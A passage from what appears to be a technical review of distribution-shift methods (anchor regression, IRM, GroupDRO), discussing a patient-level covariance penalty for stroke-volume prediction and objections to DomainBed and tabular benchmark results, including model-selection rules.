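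They used a second penalty instead, based on how the predictors' covariance matrix differs between patients:

γ · bᵀ[average of (G_e − Ḡ)²]b.

G_e is the covariance matrix for patient e, and Ḡ is its average over patients. If one feature varies about equally in all patients and another varies far more in some than in others, the penalty shifts weight towards the first feature.

The error measure was each patient's squared error divided by the variance of that patient's stroke volume. The penalised model had a lower average error than pooled ridge regression and GroupDRO, whether 20 or 127 training patients had recorded outcomes. With outcomes for all 127, its error was also lower at every step as the average was narrowed from all patients to the few with the largest errors.

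Saengkyongam and colleagues considered whether the penalty helps only by shrinking all predictions towards zero. They report that the rank correlation between predicted and true changes stayed at about 0.8 for the typical patient, similar to ridge regression. So the model still follows the ups and downs, but shrinkage could still explain the benefit, because halving every prediction leaves the ranks unchanged. A better argument against that explanation is that ridge regression, whose tuning included very strong penalties, could also shrink its predictions.

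The patients with the largest errors are not necessarily those with the largest shift either, because dividing by the variance makes errors look large for anyone whose stroke volume barely changed. Choosing γ was again difficult, since a version tuned on the test patient did much better than the one tuned on other patients.

### Objections to the benchmarks

Average accuracy may be the wrong measure for methods that aim to limit the worst errors. DomainBed's comparison with earlier published results gives this objection some support. Ordinary training had a higher average than the best earlier method on four datasets. The table instead shows accuracy in each method's worst environment.

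| Dataset | Ordinary training, worst environment | Best earlier method, worst environment |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| PACS | 78.0% | 78.6% |
| VLCS | 63.3% | 67.6% |
| Office-Home | 53.4% | 52.3% |

Ordinary training wins all four comparisons when methods are judged by their average performance but only two when they are judged by their performance on the worst environment, so the choice of measure can change the winner. The table is not evidence about IRM or anchor regression, because these earlier methods are not the penalties discussed here and some may have used smaller networks.

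The objection is weaker against the tabular results. Nastl and Hardt report accuracy in the new environments separately, so a failure there would be visible even if the model did well on familiar data. They also measured the drop in accuracy from familiar to new environments, which a robust method should reduce, and found no advantage for causal features. However, a model may do much worse on some groups within the new environments, and overall accuracy would not show this.

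Another objection is that the shifts in a benchmark may not resemble those in its training data, or may be too weak to matter. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves ask why a network trained on realistic pictures should be able to classify cartoons. They note that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes how an image looks but probably not its correct label. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) derive a condition for a useful test of causal methods. The misleading relationships must reverse in the new environment or become much weaker compared with the noise. In benchmarks that meet this condition, methods that are more accurate on familiar data are not reliably more accurate on new data.

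The light-tunnel results fit this objection, because the new shifts there resembled the old ones and the penalty helped. But if most real shifts are mild or of a new kind, the benchmarks are a fair guide to what a typical user can expect. Nastl and Hardt say it is up to advocates of causal methods to find real datasets where these methods succeed. They suggest two medical tasks, including predicting deaths in a hospital before and after a change in its information system.

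Another objection is that choosing settings on familiar data favours ordinary training. DomainBed's oracle rule removes this advantage, and the objection holds on Colored MNIST, where the rule raised IRM's accuracy from 51.8% to 70.2% and that of ordinary training from 52.0% to 58.5%. On the other six datasets, ordinary training averages 70.7% under the oracle rule and IRM averages 69.0%, so better selection would not have put IRM ahead there.

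Leaving out whole environments, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend for anchor regression, did not solve the problem in DomainBed. On Colored MNIST, it reduced the accuracy of ordinary training to 34.2% and that of IRM to 36.3%. Only two environments remain once the test environment is hidden, so leaving out another means each trial fit uses one, and IRM cannot compare environments. Anchor regression would have the same difficulty, because with a single environment it reduces to OLS for every γ. Leaving out environments requires at least three training environments, and preferably many more.

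Nastl and Hardt chose every model by its accuracy on familiar data, so this objection to their results on IRM and V-REx remains unanswered. It would matter just as much if someone added anchor regression to such a benchmark, because choosing by accuracy on familiar data would usually select a γ close to 1, and anchor regression would then tie with ordinary training almost automatically.
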